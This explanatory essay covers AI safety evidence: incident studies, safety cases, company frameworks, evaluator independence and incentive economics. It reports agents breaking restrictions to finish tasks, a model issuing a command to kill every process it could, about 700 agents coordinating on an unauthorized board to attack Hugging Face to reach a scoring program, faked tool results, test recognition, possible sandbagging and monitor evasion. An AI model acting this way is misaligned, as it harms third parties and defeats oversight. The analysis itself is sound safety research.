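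Next, the investigators would change one condition at a time. Suppose they removed only the contest's request to use GitHub, and the model published its results in 1 of 50 runs. The conflict between the instructions would then be a likely cause, because chance alone would produce such a large gap only about twice in 1,000 comparisons. They could then put the request back and repeat the original instruction halfway through, to test whether the model forgets it.

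To turn the case into a test, the developer would write many tasks with the same kind of conflict in different settings and keep some of them out of training. After trying to fix the fault, they would run the old and new models on all the tasks, then compare the results with behaviour in real use.

The retest has to include the old model because developers pick these tasks after seeing it misbehave on them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs on a large set of similar tasks, and the developer collects 20 tasks on which it happened to misbehave. A new version misbehaves on only 2 of the 20, which looks like a 90% improvement. But the old model would also misbehave on about 2 if it were run on the same 20 tasks again.

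After pausing internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI built tests from incidents. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This is better evidence about causes than many transcripts would be, because OpenAI changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change.

OpenAI also reports that improving on the incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it doesn't give the failure rates before and after, or the number of sessions. It also added a new monitor and gave users more control around the same time, so a fall in incidents could have come from any of these changes.

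OpenAI also did not give the number of sessions when it said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent sessions without such a case would put the upper bound on the rate at 1 in 1,000, while 300 would put it at 1 in 100.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. Someone who rated severity by what could have happened might have rated this case as more severe. OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original action, so the fairest comparison would apply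 the old and new safeguards to the same replays.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing and for describing what happened, but argues that reducing the number of incidents doesn't fix a model that will still break restrictions to finish a task. The incident-derived tests can't settle this, because they cover only kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already noticed. Incidents that happen after the fix would make a better test of it.

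### The Hugging Face incident as a case study

Some incidents are too large or too dangerous to repeat. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and about 700 of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This qualitative study tried to reconstruct and explain one event, not to estimate a rate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

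The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chain of thought, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can't show how agents behaved if they used the board but stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board. METR then traced 100 random messages back to their senders and concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

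Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators could not read them all. They used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search, classify and summarise the material, and checked samples by hand.

To study motives, METR had these analysis agents examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysis agents recorded every motive that appeared in an agent's reasoning, so one agent could have several.

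| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
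| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scoring program for around 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for cheating. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it.

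The study leaves little doubt that agents can organise themselves in this way, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do. About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. These agents read the same messages and gave one another assignments, so the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200, and we can't conclude that such an agent has a 58% chance of joining an attack.

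METR's account of the causes relies heavily on what the agents wrote, so Summerfield and colleagues' warning about reading too much into a chain of thought applies. Obedience could also explain part of the behaviour. A quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators could not test these explanations on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Running similar agents in a sealed environment, with only solvable tasks, would show whether the impossible tasks affected the behaviour.

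METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. It had no time to check the motive classifications in detail. The analysis agents once overlooked a large amount of data, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had presented a misleading picture. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, although all the cases METR found were small experiments.

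The terms of access also limited the study. OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreed questions didn't include how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the omissions noted in its report. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

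According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fix would address the cause. Such investigations could take weeks or months. A commenter on the report's forum page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, calls for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

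### Asking experts in a structured way

Even a complete account of the Hugging Face incident wouldn't show how likely a similar one is next year. When there is nothing to count, organisations often ask experts for estimates, and a structured procedure makes those estimates easier to check.

The question put to the experts has to be precise enough for later events to settle it. If organisers ask whether agents are "likely to collude", each expert may interpret the question differently. They could instead ask how many of 10,000 day-long coding sessions with a certain model will include one agent helping another break an explicit rule. Each expert studies the same evidence and privately gives a best estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. The experts then discuss their reasons and privately answer again. Answering privately makes them less likely to all follow the most senior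 person.

Summerfield and colleagues write that most scheming papers come from a small, tight-knit community at risk of groupthink. An expert panel on scheming should therefore include some people from outside that community, such as accident investigators or psychologists.

To check the experts' calibration, organisers ask additional questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn. If only five of an expert's ten 90% ranges contain the right answer, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 tries. Cooke's classical model uses these results to weight the experts' answers. It also gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow, since anyone can capture the right answer with a very wide range.

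The calibration questions should resemble the question the panel has to answer. For a panel on biological risk, a good one would ask about novices' success rates in the laboratory trial, which experts and skilled forecasters greatly overestimated. Few AI risks have produced results that organisers could use this way, so they may have to use questions that are only loosely related.

Different ways of combining expert estimates can give different results. If three experts estimate 0.1, 1 and 5 failures per 1,000 sessions, the ordinary average is 2.0 and the geometric mean is 0.8. A reader who sees only these averages cannot tell that the highest estimate is 50 times the lowest. The organisers should therefore publish every estimate with its range, the reasons for large disagreements, the method of combination, the calibration results and any conflicts of interest.

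A panel's estimate can also supply the starting odds for Bayes' rule. If the panel records it before an incident happens, nobody can adjust the odds afterwards to get the conclusion they want.

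## How strong should the evidence for safety be, and who must supply it?

If a panel of experts puts the chance of a serious AI accident next year at 1%, somebody still has to decide whether 1% is enough to act on. That depends on how bad the accident would be and how much it would cost to prevent.

### Acting on a small probability

Suppose a precaution costs C and would remove a share r of a loss L. If the loss has probability p, the precaution saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth taking when

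p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L).

For example, a company could spend $10 million on monitoring that would halve the $5 billion loss from an accident. The threshold probability of the accident is $10 million / (0.5 × $5 billion), or 0.4%. If the actual probability is 1%, the monitoring would save $25 million on average, so it is worth buying even though the accident probably won't happen.

Under the formula, waiting to be 95% sure of the danger before acting is right only for a precaution that costs about $2.4 billion. Someone who always waited for 95% would turn down the $10 million monitoring at a probability of 50%, even though it would save $1.25 billion on average.

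The 95% confidence level in a statistical test is a different kind of threshold. The laboratory trial with novices found no statistically significant effect of AI, but its results didn't rule out a large one. Whether to pay for a safeguard against that possibility depends on the safeguard's price and the harm it would prevent, which a significance test doesn't take into account.

The rule also works when the probability itself is uncertain. If one expert says 0.1%, another says 1%, and each is equally likely to be right, the average is 0.55% and the monitoring is worth buying. The ordinary average is the right one here because the expected saving is proportional to the probability. The geometric mean would be 0.32%, which is below the threshold.

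Waiting for better evidence can still be the right decision. Suppose the loss will happen only if the system has a particular flaw, and a $1 million study would show for certain whether it has that flaw. The company could buy the monitoring now, or do the study first and buy the monitoring only if the study finds the flaw.

| Probability of the flaw | Expected gain from acting now | Expected gain from studying first, if nothing goes wrong meanwhile | Act now if a real flaw has more than this chance of causing the loss during the study |
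|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.5 million | $11.5 million | 72% |
| 20% | $490 million | $497 million | 1.4% |

At 0.5%, the study would very probably save the company $10 million, so the company should wait for it unless the accident is likely to happen before the study ends. At 20%, even a small risk of the accident happening during the study outweighs the possible saving.

A study that can't change the decision isn't worth waiting for. If a flawed system would pass a safety test half the time and a sound one would always pass, a pass lowers the probability of a flaw from 20% to 11%, still far above the 0.4% threshold. Getting below that threshold would take six passes on independent tests, and tests of the same model are rarely independent.

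One weakness of the rule is that r and L are often guesses too. If someone sets L at the value of every human life, almost any precaution looks worthwhile at almost any probability, including precautions that conflict with one another. The rule also assumes that whoever decides cares about the whole loss. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $5 billion, its own threshold would be 4% instead of 0.4%, so it could reasonably ask for stronger evidence of danger than the public would want.

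### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice between acting and waiting, usually with even less idea of the probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that AI changes so quickly that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late could leave society exposed to serious risks.

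Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for evidence-based AI policy, in which rules follow from a scientific understanding of the risks and what reduces them. The best argument for this approach is that plausible rules can be wrong. For example, a rule based on the forecasts for the laboratory trial would have assumed far more help from AI than the trial found. A law that required high refusal rates would have favored chatbots that turn away people in crisis. Once a rule exists, companies build departments and products around it, which can make it hard to remove.

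Stephen Casper and colleagues disagree in their 2025 paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but argue that too high a standard leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks. They also argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Their argument is strongest where the companies that would pay to comply with a rule also control the evidence for it. Outsiders can't count failures in conversations they can't see, and a new kind of accident has no record. A lack of evidence of harm may only mean that nobody with access has looked for it.

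Both sides want governments to help produce evidence, so they disagree less about disclosure than about costly restrictions. The decision rule explains this difference, because publishing test results is cheap and even a small probability of harm can justify it. A pause in training that cost $1 billion and halved the same $5 billion loss would be justified only if the probability of that loss were at least 40%. A pause therefore needs much stronger evidence than a reporting duty does, unless the possible loss is also much larger.

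### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most advanced AI models, arguing that the companies building them should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

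A safety case sets out a claim, an argument and evidence, so that someone who doubts the claim can see which step to challenge. The claim might be that a coding agent won't destroy important data during three months of use inside the company. The argument could be that the agent rarely tries to delete data without permission, that a monitor blocks most attempts, and that the company can restore what is lost. The evidence would then include the agent's failure rate in tests, the monitor's error rate and the result of a practice recovery.

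Requiring a safety case also shifts the burden of proof. Critics normally have to show that a system is dangerous before anyone stops it, but a safety case requires the developer to show that it is safe enough before going ahead. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. The trial did not prove that AI helps novices in the laboratory, so it would not have justified a restriction if critics had to prove that. It also did not rule out that AI more than doubles novices' success rate, so it would not have justified a release without safeguards if the developer had to rule that out.

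But shifting the burden of proof to developers can go too far. Ruling out very rare failures requires testing on millions of tasks, so a developer could spend years on a safe system without proving it safe. The requirement has to include a stated level of acceptable risk, which should depend on what the system will be able to do.

### What OpenAI now requires of itself

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to capability. It bars the company from deploying a model at the High capability level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At the Critical level, the company also needs such safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

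In August 2026, OpenAI said it would keep its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller ones to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The largest run would use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that AI's growing complexity makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

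The proposed case would cover training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to remove tasks that reward cheating and to track whether models recognise tests, with limits that would block a run. It also wants them to keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. For containment, developers would attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models work) to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. Monitors would aim to catch as much misbehaviour as possible.

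*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review the case. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause all affected runs.

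The dissent report is probably the best part of the proposal, because a team that wants to start its training run has an obvious reason to choose favourable evidence. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and giving people a veto doesn't establish how much evidence they should demand. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough but considers it "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implements it.

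OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers more of a model's life cycle. It describes a safety review before a model moves to the next of three stages.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox without live internet access | Containment and monitoring, since alignment is still uncertain |
| Internal deployment | Practical work for OpenAI's staff | Alignment and system-level controls, along with monitoring |
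| External deployment | Work for people and organisations more broadly | Alignment and system-level controls, along with monitoring |

The kind of evidence needed therefore depends on what the model can access. In the research stage, the main question is whether the sandbox holds, and OpenAI tests this by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. An employee's agent may have access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. OpenAI therefore needs better evidence of how the model will behave when it has a choice.

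OpenAI says it asks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is a judgement, which OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review. It would be easier to check if OpenAI set a maximum acceptable failure rate for each stage.

### Anthropic's separate lines of argument

Models may recognise tests and behave differently in them, which weakens this kind of evidence. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report addresses this problem. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company has made its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts. But it acknowledges that its measures of test recognition are imperfect, so it also maintains arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring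 models while they do real work.

If a model behaves well in tests and monitors also find little misbehaviour in use, the two results are more convincing together than either is alone. A model that had only learned to pass tests would probably be caught misbehaving in ordinary work eventually.

But the two arguments aren't fully independent. Anthropic warns that models may also understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe. A model that can tell when it is being tested may well be able to tell when nobody is watching, and so could get past both checks. The company also worries that models may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because a person told them to or because a low score would bring less monitoring. An argument based on the model's lack of ability would then fail at the same time as one based on its good behaviour. Containment that holds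 even against a hostile model would add more to the case than another behavioural test.

### Numbers that look more certain than they are

Developers can attach numbers to a safety case, but the result may be far less reliable than it looks. In an invented example, the coding agent discussed earlier tries to delete data in 1 of 1,000 sessions, the monitor misses 5% of attempts, and recovery fails 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives one permanent loss in two million sessions.

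That assumes the failures are independent. If the agent tends to delete data when the monitor is least likely to notice, the monitor might miss half of the attempts. If the agent can also reach the backups, recovery might fail in a fifth of cases. The overall rate would then be one in 10,000, or 200 times as high, even though the agent's own failure rate is the same.

The argument itself may also contain a mistake. If there is a 1% chance that it does, and the true rate would then be 1 in 1,000, this possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. That is 20 times the risk calculated in the safety case, so refining the original calculation would hardly change the total. The developer would do better to have somebody check the argument for mistakes.

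Some of these numbers can't be checked. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from AI misuse by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm from each success. For cyberattacks, researchers can compare such estimates with real incidents, though even the total damage from cybercrime is uncertain, at about $500 billion a year with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For sophisticated biological attacks, there are effectively no modern cases to compare with. The chances of success at each stage are expert judgements, which more careful interviews can refine but not validate. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to give a biological threshold that regulators could apply today.

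A measurement can also be too imprecise for the decision that depends on it. Anthropic ran trials to see how much its models improved experts' plans for biological work, with a twofold improvement as the warning level. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for these small trials, so readers can't tell whether Opus 4.5 was really below 2.

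Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid these problems. A safety case that calls an accident "very unlikely" relies on the same guesses and makes them harder to find. Numbers are most useful for showing which assumption matters most, which for the coding agent is the monitor's error rate. A developer should publish the numbers with ranges and treat the final result as an estimate, not a measurement.

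### Turning a verbal limit into a number

Companies state many of their limits only in words. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed these on 65 criteria to find out what each company had committed to do. Anthropic has acknowledged that many models already reach one of its limits on biological weapons if the wording is read literally, and that it will probably revise the wording.

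Anterola and colleagues try to turn one such limit, on AI that speeds up AI research, into something outsiders can measure. OpenAI's version describes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's describes two years of normal progress in one year, and Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating".

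If "several months" means three, OpenAI's version implies 15 months of progress in three months, which is 12 months more than the trend. Anthropic's version also implies a gain of 12 months, but over a year. Anterola and colleagues propose the faster pace as a minimum that all three companies should be able to accept. Under their proposal, a model crosses the threshold if it causes progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

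The method measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It fits a straight line to a company's past scores, and the slope, in points per year, is the baseline r₀. The period used for the baseline has to be fixed, for example 2018–2024 or just 2024. If the baseline kept moving, the rate of progress could double every year without ever reaching five times the recent trend.

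The rate for a new model is

r = (new score − earlier score) / (time between the two releases),

where the earlier model came out at least three months before. The new model crosses the threshold if r / r₀ is 5 or more.

Anterola and colleagues apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They draw the line through two scores instead of fitting it to many. Claude 3 Opus scored 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 357 days later, scored 138, so the baseline is 16 / 357 × 365, or 16.4 points per year.

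| Comparison | Gain in points | Days | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos (under three months) | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

Mythos scored 161, short of the roughly 175 it needed to cross the threshold. The researchers read the scores off a chart, but this probably doesn't matter. If every score were wrong by a point in the least favourable direction, the multiple would be about 3.4.

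The choice of threshold matters much more. A multiple of 2.7 is above the doubling in Anthropic's limit, although that limit refers to a full year and also requires that AI probably caused much of the speed-up. A company that doubled its rate of progress for ten years would never reach a multiple of five. Anterola and colleagues intend their figure as a minimum and leave companies free to set stricter limits.

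The index also can't show why progress sped up. More computing power could have the same effect as AI doing the research, so an auditor would need data on both. The index detects the acceleration only after the stronger model exists. The scores for Mythos come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's, so outsiders can repeat the arithmetic but can't reproduce the measurements it relies on.

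The Greek news site InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published perplexity results for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

### Publishing the evidence first

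Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's study of the Hugging Face incident but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' claims. In Cotra's view, the claims are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Good scores on alignment tests don't help much, because the company may have trained its model towards the tests.

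Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy a safety method and test whether it works on their own models. Competitors rarely share such details in private, for legal and social reasons, so they learn about each other's work mostly from what is public. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry help set standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from rapid progress than people in the industry, so they might accept a different trade-off between speed and safety. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator did careful work or was too friendly to the company, which they can't do if it publishes only a verdict.

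Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential. They want to protect their training methods, and a full description of a monitor could help someone evade it. Published test questions can end up in training data. Transcripts may contain customers' private information, and the results of a biological test may themselves be dangerous.

These reasons justify withholding particular details, but not the number of trials, the failure rate, the grader's error rate or the rule for excluding results. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible. METR published its methods for the Hugging Face study but not its code or the prompts for its analysis agents. If material must stay secret, the next best option is to let an outsider examine it and explain publicly what the redactions leave out.

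Safety cases are still useful despite Cotra's argument, because a company that has to write one will discover which claims it can't support, and it can publish the evidence along with its argument. But Cotra is right that checking a vague claim more carefully doesn't make it more precise.

### What outside evaluators can establish

Outside evaluators describe their own evidence as useful but narrow. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested. He still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce says evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has, but that it is hard to tell whether they are sufficient at any given time.

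Evaluators often have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI to spend five business days examining Astra but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work, so a clean result would have ruled out fewer risks.

Outside evaluators depend on the companies they examine. METR has disclosed that its free use of AI companies' products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture, whose staff will have employee-like access at Anthropic, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist with experience in the nuclear industry, points out that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact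 with the companies during their careers. These ties remain even when disclosed, but disclosure helps readers allow for them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November 2026. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. They will assess four claims:

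- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough to investigate, and they support one another in a way that a single test score can't. For instance, a clean record in internal use is weak evidence unless OpenAI would have noticed an attempt.

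The publication rules are more restrictive. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. However, Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions and report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know where evidence is missing.

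The blogger welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three former OpenAI safety researchers object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. The evaluators' findings may still be correct, but a good result on the agreed questions wouldn't show that the company as a whole is managing its risks well.

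### What California's law requires

When NPR examined the field in autumn 2026, no law required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. Singer and colleagues call its approach "trust but verify". Companies design and carry out their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The state also collects information about serious incidents, which should help it write better rules later.

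The law concerns catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This defines the size of the loss, but it doesn't establish how probable the loss has to be before a company must delay a model, or how many tests a company needs before it can call the risk low. For a loss of exactly $1 billion, the $10 million monitoring that removes half of it would be worth buying if the probability of the loss were above 2%.

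A company's legal documents may also define terms differently from its internal rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the same legal limits on computing power. Anyone comparing two disclosures, even from one company, would have to check that both cover the same risk.

Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. They want California to improve its ability to assess models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Much will depend on how much detail the state expects in companies' frameworks. If a company has to state the number of tests, the failures and the limit it would not exceed, an official can check whether it kept to them, whereas a statement that it "tests extensively" leaves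 the state little to verify.

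## Do standards of evidence change what organisations invest in safety?

If a law or a company's own rules require quantitative evidence of safety, people have to take time from other work to produce it. Whether safety improves overall depends on what that other work was. Economists and management researchers studied this trade-off long before it came up in AI.

### Bonuses for measurable work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers based on pupils' test scores. Opponents of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

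In the model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with measured performance, and the employee decides how much time to give each task. Spending more time on one task makes it harder to spend time on the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without any bonus, because not all work is unpleasant.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, and can spend them raising the model's score on a safety benchmark or looking for unknown failures. The value of the week's work is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, so neither task is worth anything alone. The researcher has no reason to prefer either task and agrees to split the week evenly, which produces a value of 20 × 20 = 400. The company then introduces a bonus for benchmark points. Each hour spent looking for unknown failures now reduces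 the bonus the researcher could earn, so they work 50 hours on the benchmark and none on the search. The benchmark score rises, but the value of the work falls to 50 × 0 = 0.

For cases like this, in which the unmeasured task is essential, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this form contains no bonus at all. When both tasks have some value by themselves, a bonus may be worth paying. If the employer can measure only the first task, their formula for the best bonus rate amounts to

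best bonus rate = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × k).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the number of hours that each extra hour on the measured task takes away from the unmeasured one. In the denominator, r is the employee's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and k is how much the bonus rate has to rise to attract one more hour. A noisier measure therefore justifies a smaller bonus.

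Suppose an hour on the benchmark is worth $100 and an hour of searching is worth $150. If each extra benchmark hour displaces half an hour of searching, the numerator is 100 − 75 = 25, and a small bonus makes sense. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the numerator is −20, and any bonus does more harm than good. But if benchmark work makes searching easier, so that each hour leads to 0.2 extra hours of searching, the numerator rises to 130. Whether a metric harms unmeasured work therefore depends on whether measured and unmeasured work compete for people's time.

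Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, and give strong incentives only to the person doing the easily measured ones. An AI company could follow this advice by giving exploratory safety research to a separate team that isn't judged by benchmark scores.

Another way to protect unmeasured work is to weaken the rewards for the work that competes with it. In AI, the best-measured work is often making models more capable. A company that pays engineers for shipping new features will draw effort away from safety even if it has no safety metrics. Adding an equal bonus for a safety benchmark could bring some of that effort back, but it would not bring any back to the search for unknown failures.

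### Why prevention earns so little credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) uses more than a dozen case studies, in industries such as cars, semiconductors and oil, to examine why companies neglect improvements that would help them later. A team's output depends on how long people work and how productive each hour is. Maintenance, training and better tools raise productivity, but only after a delay. Skipping them frees up time immediately, and the damage also takes a while to appear.

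To use invented numbers, suppose each member of a safety testing team spends 36 hours a week running tests and 4 hours improving the team's tools. If they spend all 40 hours on tests instead, they can run 11% more from the first week. If their productivity then falls by 2% a month, the gain disappears after a little over five months, and from then on they run fewer tests than before. Managers who respond by demanding more tests make the problem worse. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap, where "capability" means the productivity of a process, not the ability of an AI model.

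Managers may also wrongly conclude that pressuring workers is effective. In one example, managers pressure workers and get the equivalent of six more productive hours from each. Two of those hours come from changes such as shorter breaks, and four come from neglecting training and improvement. Managers can't see the neglect, so they attribute all six hours to harder work and overestimate the increase in effort by a factor of three.

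Repenning and Sterman write that most organisations reward people who solve a crisis at the last minute over people who prevent one. The people who rescue troubled projects become senior managers and promote others like themselves. Their case studies show how this can happen, but not how common it is, and none of them involved AI.

A baseline can help people get some of the credit they lack for preventing failures. OpenAI's confirmation policy lowered Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% in simulated office work, so the policy's designers can claim to have prevented about 108 failures per 1,000 such tasks. They can claim this only because OpenAI also ran the model without the policy. Someone who talks colleagues out of a dangerous design has no such comparison.

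### Proving danger at NASA

In 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that engineers had asked for images of the shuttle in orbit to assess the damage, but shuttle programme managers had refused. The engineers then had to prove that the strike was dangerous without images that might have shown the damage. The Board concluded that "NASA inverted this burden of proof" and thought managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

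The standard of evidence therefore affected an immediate decision about whether to spend resources on safety. Images would have been useful even if the engineers had thought serious damage unlikely, because the possible loss was so large. If managers require proof before they fund an investigation, they may never get it.

The Board also found years of neglect. Repeated reorganisations, meant to make NASA more efficient, had reduced the safety budget. In 2000, NASA presented Congress with a programme of safety upgrades that it planned to complete by 2008, but it deferred nearly all of them or did not approve them. A government review in 1990 found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, and the Board found that the problem persisted.

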